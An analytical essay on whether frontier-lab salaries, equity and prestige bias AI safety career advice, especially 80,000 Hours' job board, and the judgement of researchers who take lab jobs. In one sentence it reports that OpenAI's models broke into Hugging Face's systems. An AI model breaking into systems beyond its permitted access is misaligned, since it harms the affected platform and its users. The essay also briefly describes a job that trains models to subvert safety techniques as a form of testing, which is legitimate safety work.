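# Do lab salaries and prestige bias AI safety career advice toward frontier-lab jobs?

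## What lab jobs offer, and what bias would mean

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They also employ people to keep those models from causing a catastrophe. Effective altruists and rationalists have long debated whether safety-minded people should take these jobs. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and rationalists are a related, largely online community devoted to clear thinking. Lab jobs pay well, usually include shares in the company and carry prestige. One criticism is that these rewards draw people, and those who advise them, away from work that would do more good.

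Suppose Hannah, a machine-learning engineer who wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, has two job offers. One is from Anthropic's alignment research team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The other is to run evaluations at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. (The second offer could equally come from a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.) If she cared only about impact, she would compare the jobs' counterfactual value, which is the good that would happen only if she took the job. This depends on replaceability, or how far someone else would do the same work if she declined. Say she would do 10 units of good at Anthropic and the runner-up would do 9, while at METR she would do 6 and the job would otherwise go unfilled. Leaving aside what the runner-up does instead, she adds 1 unit at Anthropic and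 6 at METR.

Nobody has these numbers, so people ask around. Hannah will talk to friends, old colleagues and probably someone already at a lab. She may also consult 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that came out of effective altruism. Its public job board lists openings at labs and elsewhere. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

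Hannah's advisers should first ask what the lab job consists of. A safety role is aimed mainly at reducing catastrophic risk from AI. For example, in a job like hers that Anthropic advertised as *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, recruits train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to test whether the techniques work. Capabilities work mainly makes models more powerful. Capabilities-adjacent roles, such as product engineering or sales, are neither safety work nor capabilities research, but they help the company grow.

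The line between safety and capabilities work is blurry, since an agent that causes fewer accidents is both safer and a better product. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a job on a team that tries to make severe accidents with AI agents less likely while keeping the agents effective and autonomous. The recruit works closely with the capabilities teams and needs no background in safety.

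### Salaries

Job postings from 2026 allow a direct comparison of base pay for safety work. Besides the two lab jobs above, OpenAI advertised one in misalignment research. The nonprofit jobs are all at METR. They are *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a general research job advertised in the spring, and a cyberforensics job for people who can investigate security incidents.

| Employer | Job | Annual salary | Equity |
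|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | $295,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| METR | Research | $250,000–$450,000 | No |
| METR | Evaluation execution | $286,000–$503,000 | No |
| METR | Cyberforensics | $402,048–$578,583 | No |

The midpoints of the three lab salary ranges average about $412,000, as do the midpoints of METR's three. Six postings for rather different jobs are a small sample, and the match is partly luck, but the postings show no sign of a large salary gap. METR also promises applicants base pay "competitive with top AI labs". In late 2025, a forum commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, but the commenter was answering a question about total compensation, so the figure may include more than salary.

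An August 2026 story that AI safety organisations could not find staff even at $500,000 a year is also based on METR's pay. It comes from a Business Insider visit to METR's office, which the Chinese financial news site 金融界 relayed in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). The salary and vacancies are METR's alone. METR then had 35 staff, and the top of its pay range was $503,000. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and a former OpenAI researcher, said that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of talent. She put it a little differently in an undated fundraising post, writing as elizabethbarnes that fundraising did constrain recruiting to some degree, given "the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

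METR's president, Chris Painter, pointed out in the same Business Insider report that its pay is close to the companies' pay excluding stock. If cash salary alone attracted people to labs, METR should have little trouble hiring at these rates. The stock may be what attracts them, or very few people anywhere may be able to do this work, in which case METR's vacancies aren't evidence of anyone's motives.

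METR's pay is also unrepresentative of the rest of the field, because METR sets it to compete with labs for the same researchers. A small policy nonprofit may pay far less. Government institutes hire under public-sector pay rules and have no shares to offer. In London, where the AI Security Institute is based, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000, well above ordinary British civil-service pay. The salary gap is therefore probably real for someone choosing between a lab and the government, and small or absent for Hannah.

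### Equity

Equity means company shares, or options to buy them, that form part of an employee's pay. It reaches her in stages.

The company grants Hannah shares that vest, or become her own, over time. On a common four-year schedule, none vest during the first year, a quarter vest at the end of it, and the rest vest in equal instalments. If her grant is worth $800,000 (an invented figure) and she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps $300,000 and gives up $500,000. Pay like this is called "golden handcuffs" when it makes people stay in a job longer than they think they should.

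While Anthropic was private, its staff could sell vested shares only when the company arranged a sale. That changed when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, at a valuation that KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put at $1.5 trillion. Before the listing, Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly voiced concern about recruits who came for the money and not the mission.

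Most insiders cannot sell their shares yet because of a lock-up, in which existing shareholders agree not to sell for a period after a listing. Lock-ups customarily last about 180 days, which in this case would mean until mid-May 2027, but The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported before the listing that Anthropic was considering longer ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November lists a series of later dates on which more restricted stock may become eligible for resale.

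Until then the price can change a lot. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company sold its shares at $83, trading opened at $111.50, and the price was $88.30 at the close on 20 November. Billions of insiders' shares had still to come onto the market. A holding valued at the opening price had lost about a fifth of its value on paper within days.

Anthropic adds something unusual for staff who want to give their shares away. Its job postings mention "optional equity donation matching", and an employee described the terms in late 2025. Relatively early staff get a 3:1 match on up to half of their equity, and later staff a 1:1 match on up to a quarter. For a grant worth *E*, an employee who pledges a share *p* of it at a match of *m* to 1 sends charities

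*p* × *E* × (1 + *m*).

An early employee who pledges the maximum, half her grant, therefore sends charities 0.5 × *E* × 4 = 2*E*, twice the grant's value, and keeps the other half. A later employee who pledges the maximum of a quarter sends 0.25 × *E* × 2 = 0.5*E* and keeps three quarters. Under the later terms, Hannah's hypothetical $800,000 would yield $400,000 for charity, half of it from the company.

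Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that figures for prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this philanthropy. Anthropic has separately pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

Money from a lab job is partly a private reward and partly a means of doing good. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a researcher with shares gains when the company does well, and so has a personal stake in judgements that others trust them to make.

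### Prestige

Some of a lab's prestige is career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that raise a person's later impact. If Hannah worked at Anthropic, her next employer would know that she had got through a hard selection, and she would have worked with some of the best-known people in the field. Top researchers told Axios that they care deeply about access to computing power and influence over what gets built. An executive recruiter spoke of "some ego about changing the world."

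Access to unreleased models is the hardest of these benefits to get elsewhere, as METR's work shows. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

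Hannah might see such evidence in an ordinary week at Anthropic, though she could not publish it either. METR also has some standing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then announced that it would invite METR to help investigate.

### A definition of bias

A choice or a piece of advice should count as biased only if pay and status influence it in a way the person does not endorse. They influence it if it would change when all the options had equal pay and status and the evidence about impact stayed the same. A person can therefore take the better-paid job without being biased.

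The clause about evidence matters because pay and status can themselves affect impact. If Hannah would give her shares to good charities, the donations count as impact, and so does any career capital she would later put to use. The test equalises only the comfort, security and admiration. In practice, these personal benefits are hard to separate from impact, and a person who likes the comfort has a strong motive to overrate the donations.

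Suppose Hannah thinks she would do more good at METR but takes the Anthropic job because she wants to buy a house and support her parents. She knows she would have chosen METR if the pay were equal, and she stands by her decision. Under the definition, her choice is partly self-interested but not biased.

Now suppose she thought METR was the better option until Anthropic's offer arrived, and over the next two weeks became convinced by the case for working inside a lab, though she had seen no new evidence. If the offers had been equal, she would have kept her old view, and she would be dismayed to learn this. Her change of mind is a bias caused by motivated reasoning, since she adopted the new belief because it was welcome and not because the evidence supported it. The bias is hard for her to detect because it feels like having thought the question through.

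In another version, Hannah reasons well from bad advice. Her adviser owns no shares and has nothing to gain. But the adviser's most successful friends all went to labs, and everyone at conferences talks about labs, so the adviser thinks of labs first when someone asks where the important work is. If pay and status had always been equal at labs and elsewhere, the adviser would have recommended METR. The advice is biased even though nobody was greedy, and it biases Hannah's choice.

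She may also be right to go to Anthropic. If she would choose it with pay and status equal, she is not biased by this definition, however rich she becomes. The definition also covers bias against labs. In circles that look down on lab employees, a person can turn down a lab job to keep her friends' good opinion and believe she decided on the merits.

### The charge in four premises

Put in these terms, the complaint about lab jobs is an argument with four premises:

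1. Lab jobs offer more pay and status than other safety work.
2. Career advice leans toward labs because of that gap.
3. The gap also bends the judgement of the people who choose.
4. Work outside the labs would do more good at the margin, meaning with one more capable person in it.

The conclusion is that safety-minded people end up in labs when they would do more good elsewhere. Either skewed advice or biased judgement among the people choosing jobs could produce that result on its own, so a critic needs to show only one. The other premises are harder to do without. Without a gap between what labs and other employers offer, nothing would cause the bias. Between Anthropic and METR, that gap is mostly in equity and access to models. And if work outside the labs is not worth more, people swayed toward labs by money and status are choosing for a bad reason but still ending up in the right jobs.

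## Does 80,000 Hours steer people toward lab jobs?

The premise about advice is that it leans toward labs, and that it does so because labs offer more pay and status. 80,000 Hours is the best-documented case, because its staff have argued with critics in public for years. In 2023 and early 2024 they sent readers to lab jobs, including some that had little to do with safety, and openly defended doing so. They have since become much more selective. There is less evidence that pay and status caused them to favor labs.

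### Jobs listed for career capital

The earliest dispute was about what a listing on the 80,000 Hours job board meant. 80,000 Hours lists some jobs because the work should help with a major problem, and others because they build career capital. One critic had always thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs. After learning otherwise, the critic ran a Twitter poll for effective altruists, telling them that the board mixed the two kinds of job with no way to tell them apart and asking whether they had known this and whether it mattered. Of 140 voters, 55% said they had not known and thought it was important. The other answers got about 15% each.

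The Twitter poll probably overstates the confusion because its question included the complaint. But it still means that about 77 people had misunderstood the job board and were bothered by that.

80,000 Hours staff replied that they couldn't score impact and career capital separately, because every job on the board offers some of both. They rewrote their explanation of how they choose jobs. They also planned to highlight the organisations they recommended most and to link each employer to its page on the Effective Altruism Forum, where users could read discussions of it. In September 2023 the critic called the complaint mostly resolved.

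In August 2026 the critic added a note that the board looked misleading again, without saying why. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, told the critic in an undated reply that career-capital jobs each carry a "Career development" tag. Such tags may not help much, though. The EA Opportunities Board, a separate site, labels each job with its "routes to impact", and one Anthropic research job there is labeled for both direct impact and career capital, with no indication of which matters more.

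In May 2023, a forum user called Remmelt wrote to 80,000 Hours to complain about its listings for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The job board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help users tackle the world's most pressing problems. The listings included an IT support engineer to look after OpenAI's Mac computers and a product manager to prototype services for Anthropic's users. Both roles are close to capabilities work.

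Staff removed one listing, a software job that now looked closer to capabilities work than when they had added it. Remmelt published the letter in February 2024, and staff removed another listing, for a "prompt engineer and librarian". Staff also discovered that they had accidentally deleted the links from the labs' entries to their own article on the risks of working there, and restored them.

They defended the rest. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote that article, replied that a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. So at that point 80,000 Hours was deliberately steering some readers toward jobs that helped labs grow, because it believed that what those readers learned there would be worth it.

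### The case for removing OpenAI

A few months later, several of OpenAI's senior safety staff resigned. In July 2024 Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that the board should drop every OpenAI job. Raemon, a moderator of the rationalist forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic's jobs should go too but found that case less clear. The argument runs roughly as follows:

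1. OpenAI does not keep its word. It promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It gave the team far less, then disbanded it. It also used agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company.
2. Safety staff can't change much from inside. Two waves of alignment researchers had left, and several in the second wave said they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.
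3. Anyone who could still do good there would need a clear plan and an unusual ability to hold on to their own judgement under pressure.
4. A job board mostly reaches people who have neither.

Raemon concluded that a few individuals might be right to join OpenAI, but that a careers organisation shouldn't be sending it a stream of applicants. This argument doesn't depend on how much OpenAI pays.

In reply, Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative but said that the job board does not endorse organisations. It lists jobs in which a person can do good work on an important problem, sometimes at companies whose mission Barnes disagrees with. About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies.

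Barnes made a good argument that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if competitors couldn't steal its models. A security engineer can help prevent that theft whether or not the company's leaders listen to her about anything else. Raemon still disagreed, but only weakly, and did not press the point.

Alignment jobs are harder to defend this way, because their labels can be wrong. Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that one OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher was really for a capabilities job, and asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI were mislabelling jobs. Barnes mostly relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams and did not expect them to be outright lies. But Barnes said 80,000 Hours might stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less about safety. This test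 is reasonable but slow, since a recruit could spend a year in the wrong job before 80,000 Hours removed the listing.

### Whether a listing is a recommendation

Other commenters doubted that 80,000 Hours could list a job without seeming to vouch for the employer. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that its brand is about careers that do good, so many readers will assume it approves of the companies on its board. He suggested splitting the board into one section only for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another, preferably under a different name, for any job that might do good.

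Nobody in the thread had data on how readers see the listings. Cotton-Barratt said he would reconsider if a survey found that under 10% of users took them as a kind of endorsement. The Twitter poll doesn't help here because it asked about career capital, not employers.

80,000 Hours has given readers some grounds for the assumption. Its website files its Anthropic material under "Top-recommended organisations". In 2026, the board's manager defended its selection standards by saying they make clear which options 80,000 Hours thinks are best. Strictly, "options" means jobs, not companies, but a casual reader could easily miss the distinction.

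Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted franker descriptions from 80,000 Hours. He compared it to a rating agency, which is no use if it can't give bad ratings. In his draft text for OpenAI's entry, he likened a job there to working for a tobacco company to make it less harmful, and recommended against every role outside safety and security.

A commenter, Elizabeth, asked what good a listing could do. Hannah already knows that the most famous AI companies hire safety researchers. If a listing changes her decision, it probably does so by making the job look approved. Jeff Kaufman, who otherwise defended the board, agreed that anyone suited to OpenAI's safety jobs almost certainly knows about them already. He thought this made the listings nearly harmless as well as nearly useless. That seems right for Hannah, but less so for a security specialist who had never considered an AI company,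 and Elizabeth allowed for that exception.

In the end, Barnes kept the job listings but changed their wording. In early July, 80,000 Hours described OpenAI as a "leading" company in the note on its listings and said it recommended specific positions there. By 8 August, it described OpenAI as a "frontier" company and said only that it posted the positions. It had also added a mention of concerns about OpenAI's treatment of staff. On the listings for all three big labs, it had changed the description of a link from "considerations" to concerns about doing harm.

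### What the board lists now

Barnes later described a stricter policy in a reply collected in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*. The board does not post capabilities roles at frontier companies. It also does not post jobs that staff think are harmful, even if a well-meaning recruit might do less harm than someone else. Barnes might make an exception for a job where the average recruit would make things worse but a user of the board would make them better, though Barnes could not think of one.

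Barnes was answering Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had complained about dozens of lab job listings, some of them in capabilities work and lobbying. Barnes asked which listings he meant. Miller replied that there is no serious reason to think anyone can reliably align superintelligent AI. If he is right, safety research at the labs only creates a false sense of security. 80,000 Hours could not meet that objection by choosing listings more carefully, and much of the objection also applies to alignment research outside the labs.

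It is hard to say how many lab jobs the board lists today. In the latest count from the debate, Remmelt found 33 Anthropic jobs in July 2024 but did not sort them by type. Even a current count would need a baseline, such as the number of safety vacancies at labs and elsewhere.

The job board's focus on AI has clearly grown. In July 2026 its manager announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI could transform the world within five years. The board still lists junior jobs in those fields, mainly for the career capital they offer. About 88% of users were already clicking only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. But that category includes METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as Anthropic, so the figure doesn't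 measure a preference for labs.

### The career review

Hilton's June 2023 article was a career review, 80,000 Hours' term for a guide to one line of work. He recommended labs partly as places to gain career capital, describing them as high-performing organisations with "excellent reputations" where a reader would earn a credential and make impressive contacts. He also urged readers to take enormous care before joining a company that might do great harm.

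80,000 Hours substantially revised its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) in August 2024. The new version lists high pay and prestige among the advantages of lab jobs. It also lists a related disadvantage, the danger that financial and social incentives will make it harder to think objectively about risk. The overall recommendation is "it's complicated".

The advice on non-safety jobs is now almost the opposite of what Hilton told Remmelt six months earlier. The guide warns that most lab jobs, including sales, marketing, human resources and research on more powerful models, mainly speed up the development of dangerous technology. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

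The guide still recommends safety, security and some governance roles at labs, and ranks a few of them among the most valuable jobs anywhere. It also names alternatives, including METR, Redwood Research, academic groups and the British and American government institutes, and suggests that these could be as good or better for some people. Hannah would think well of both her offers after reading it, but it would have warned her about a marketing job at Anthropic.

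More recent advice is for people who already work at labs or soon will. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page published in 2026, tells them they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". The page gives three examples from OpenAI. Some current employees objected to the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung left and became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In October 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin followed with an episode titled *It's time for frontier AI staff to reassess their work*. Neither the page nor the episode reads like recruitment for the labs.

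The rest of the site doesn't seem to focus on them either. 80,000 Hours tags 25 items in its archive with "AI companies", 90 with technical safety research and 105 with AI policy. The tags can overlap, and some of the items about companies are critical, so the counts are only a rough guide to what staff think about.

### Is the lean caused by pay and prestige?

80,000 Hours still favours certain lab jobs. That is bias only if its advice would change with pay and status equal.

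There is little public evidence that pay influences 80,000 Hours' advice. When staff defended particular listings, they talked about useful work and career capital, never salaries. The guide treats high pay as a benefit to the employee, a possible source of donations and a threat to her judgement. Salaries could still influence staff who don't mention them, but a critic would need some evidence that they do.

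Prestige clearly mattered, because Hilton gave the labs' reputations as a reason to work there. Career capital counts as impact, so this isn't automatically bias, but it would be if the labs' glamour led Hilton to overrate the credential. 80,000 Hours still believes that for many people the career capital from a lab is among the best available in AI safety. To check this, it would have to compare what people do after jobs at labs with what they do after jobs at places like METR.

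The job board may list many lab jobs simply because labs have many vacancies. In mid-2026 the job site refresh.cv showed 379 open roles at Anthropic, while METR had 35 staff in total. Most of Anthropic's openings were surely not safety roles, and the first few on the site were in finance, marketing and partnerships. But if even one in ten were in safety or security, Anthropic would have had more such vacancies than METR had employees. A board that held every employer to the same standard could therefore still list many more jobs from Anthropic. Vacancies would not explain Hilton's defence of non-safety jobs, but his belief in career capital is enough to explain that.

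Status may have had more influence through the people 80,000 Hours consults. It based the guide on three surveys of people it considers experts. In the first, it asked whether people worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and it published the answers anonymously. One respondent argued that because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, one more person would add only a six-thousandth to capabilities work, while the skills they gained might help safety much more. 80,000 Hours quotes this argument but is wary of it, because people could use the same reasoning to justify unethical acts.

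Anonymity lets experts speak freely, but it also keeps readers from knowing whether this one had a lab salary or shares. Many of the people who know most about labs work at them. The guide recommends eight podcast interviews, and four of the guests have worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The people it thanks for comments include Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, but also Zach Stein-Perlman, whose site AI Lab Watch grades companies on safety. If the advice is biased, contact with lab staff is a likely cause, much as with Hannah's adviser whose friends had all gone to labs. That is only a possibility, though, and the contacts may be right.

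The remaining suspicion is that funding and family ties might influence 80,000 Hours' advice. According to the EA Forum's page *80 000 hours*, the organisation had received over $9.8 million from Coefficient Giving and about $1.4 million in total from two smaller funders by July 2022. In a footnote to the career review, 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei. She is Anthropic's president and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours included the footnote because the review links to an article by Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic.

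This is a real conflict of interest. A co-founder of the organisation's largest funder has a family fortune that depends partly on how well the labs do, and staff might hesitate to offend him even if nobody asks them to. 80,000 Hours disclosed the tie, so readers can take it into account, but the tie doesn't show that anyone changed a listing or softened what they wrote.

80,000 Hours grew more critical of labs between 2023 and 2024, as the shares gained value. If the shares had shaped its advice, one would expect it to have grown friendlier. But it was hardest on OpenAI, and Remmelt still counted 33 Anthropic jobs after 80,000 Hours cut OpenAI's listings. Favouritism toward Anthropic could explain this, but it seems more likely that 80,000 Hours was reacting to OpenAI's recently broken promises. Its response to a scandal of the same size at Anthropic would be a better test.

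## Do money and status distort the judgement of people who take lab jobs?

Money and status probably distort some people's judgement. In experiments, even small stakes change how people read ambiguous evidence, and the evidence about lab jobs is very ambiguous. But nobody seems to have measured the effect among AI safety workers, and it is hard to tell a rationalisation from an honest disagreement. For example, when Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in late 2025, he explained his reasons at length, but readers still disagreed about his motives.

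### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how dangerous AI might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help Anthropic design its model Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave. He thought the work suited him unusually well, and he wanted to see frontier AI up close after years of writing about it from a distance.

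He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, since it was unusually likely to do things like share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation. He wasn't sure of this, but he didn't think his choice depended on it, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

He also gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to try.

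Greg Colbourn, a commenter, said that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith knew "deep down" that taking the job was wrong. Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections were. Holly Elmore, who founded Pause AI US to campaign for a halt to AI development, called Carlsmith a "sellout" and his post "grade A cope". Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for *The moral critic of the AI industry*, had sympathised with Carlsmith until her reaction made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. A reader of Elmore's page about the interview thought the move was probably a bad decision, and asked whether she had explained the word "sellout" anywhere.

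That reader's position is easy to overlook. Carlsmith could have made a mistake without money or status having anything to do with it.

Carlsmith's concessions don't show whether money or status distorted his judgement. Colbourn took them as signs of a guilty conscience, but someone who had weighed the job honestly would have made them too. It would help to know how Carlsmith compared Anthropic with his other options. He said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that question.

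### Motivated reasoning before accepting

Motivated reasoning can begin before someone starts a lab job. Suppose Hannah gets an offer from Anthropic and begins to view labs more favourably. The offer may have biased her, but she also met the team and heard about its projects during interviews, which may have given her a good reason to change her mind.

The clearest admission of motivated reasoning comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this and began working to reduce the risks of AI.

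Bengio's story is good evidence that a brilliant scientist can fool himself for years, but he was describing research he loved, so it isn't evidence that pay was the cause. People at METR presumably love their work too, and a campaigner against the labs would find it painful to discover that the labs were doing good.

He now asks lab staff who truly prioritise safety to leave. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also has an interest in whether they leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and told readers that it needs people like them.

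### Equity as a conflict of interest

Suppose Hannah joins Anthropic and after a few years owns $800,000 of vested shares. She tests a new model and has to say whether it is safe to release. If reporting that it is unsafe would delay the release and lower the share price by 10%, the report would cost her $80,000.

Giving shares away reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. If she has pledged a quarter of her shares under Anthropic's one-for-one match, the same fall in price would cost charities $40,000, which would give her an unselfish reason to hope the model is safe.

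A commenter raised this problem with Carlsmith after his announcement. The commenter argued that someone hired to help decide Claude's behavior should first make sure they would not lose a fortune if they concluded that more training or deployment was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that the shares had almost no effect on their decisions. The employee said the loss never seemed to come to mind when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, and admitted to being biased in many ways, by friends and colleagues, a stable high-status job and the appeal of being in the know. But the employee still insisted that the shares were a tiny part of the total.

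The commenter who had raised the problem replied that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. Few people would think about their shares if it were obvious that a model would kill everyone, but humanity is so bad at measuring AI risk that the danger will rarely be obvious.

This is the stronger argument. The employee may well be right that colleagues matter more than shares, but both can bias the same person, and shares are much easier to give up than colleagues.

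One participant suggested that keeping shares in the company may make an employee's calls for caution more persuasive to colleagues, because she can tell them that caution will cost her money too. Outsiders probably wouldn't find her more credible, since they struggle to tell what is in the company's interest.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the equity for now, partly because he could donate the money. He also wanted security, freedom in his later career, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children, and he acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and might give up the equity if his role or the situation changed.

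Taking the shares partly for his own benefit isn't a bias by itself, but it becomes one if the shares later change his view of what is safe. A weakness in the plan is that he will have to judge for himself whether that has happened.

Carlsmith also considered how a lab could pay safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as their colleagues' pay. Expecting them to give up their shares for nothing would make safety roles less attractive than capabilities roles, especially to researchers who care about both safety and money. But an employee paid in cash may still keep quiet to protect her salary.

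Anthropic has tried to screen for the problem. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) relayed an Axios report that interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous site that the honest answer had been "not happy". The question can reveal whether someone has thought about the conflict, but applicants can guess what the company wants to hear, and they don't yet have shares to lose.

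### Golden handcuffs

Hannah may stay at Anthropic because of her unvested shares even though she thinks she should leave. The shares may also lead her to find a respectable reason to stay, in which case they have affected her judgement as well as her behaviour.

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, after four months at Anthropic, and warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that his first shares would have vested after six months, so he left with none. Coxon said he therefore no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

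Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably until their stock had vested. This timing is consistent with unvested shares delaying resignations. But it could also take years to lose faith in an employer, and people whose shares have vested can better afford to quit.

As a precaution, Carlsmith kept his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and could afford for its shares to fall. This is probably the most practical safeguard against staying in a job for the money, though someone who can afford to lose her unvested shares may still be reluctant to give them up.

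### The influence of colleagues

Elmore has argued that people who work for frontier labs "will be corrupted". In her view, they enjoy the money and prestige and tell themselves that they will make the company safer, but one effective altruist cannot change a company of a thousand people racing its competitors, and the company ends up changing the employee. In 2016, she supported placing safety people at OpenAI, when the labs were small enough for newcomers to shape their culture, but she thought this stopped working around the release of ChatGPT.

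One commenter replied that her claim was overstated and didn't match their own impression of people at labs. They asked why she thought corruption was inevitable and what form it took. Another listed reasons to work at a lab, including well-resourced safety research, the chance to blow the whistle and influence over other employees.

A third turned her claim into two hypotheses. The first is that people underestimate how much money and prestige will influence their beliefs. The second is that they overestimate how much they will influence others compared with how much others will influence them. Both are much more plausible than the claim that everyone gets corrupted, and both would also apply to offices full of AI pessimists.

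Coxon described a similar influence, though not the corruption Elmore had in mind. Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, quoted him on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues. He said they had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible, even if there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control. Coxon also told Mills that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive, and that it helped people justify continuing.

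This kind of fatalism spreads even among people who are not greedy, and it may be correct. If one researcher's resignation would not slow the race, staying to make a model safer could be the better choice. Coxon was describing other people's reasons after four months at Anthropic. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, but by November 2026 it had more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A new safety researcher might therefore spend more time than early staff did around people who joined for reasons other than safety.

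Carlsmith expected some of this influence. He planned to keep talking to people with a variety of views, and he had already published many of his own, so outsiders can see how his views change. But he refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn something from them. That seems right, although it means that outsiders could interpret a future change of mind as either learning or influence.

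### Silence

Money can also stop people from saying what they think, even when it hasn't distorted their judgement. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported this in Vox, OpenAI dropped the terms, released former staff from them and said that it would not take back vested equity.

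Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring, though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal shows that not everyone gave in to the financial pressure. But until the terms became public, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no criticisms or because criticising the company would have ruined them financially. Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements too. Carlsmith called them bad, and noted that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

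Elmore thinks the greater harm comes from informal pressure. She says effective altruists avoid speaking out about AI danger because they want a lab to hire them or because they defer to friends who work at one. One commenter replied that this pressure was probably worse for people seeking AI policy jobs, and that having worked at a lab gives people more expertise and a better platform.

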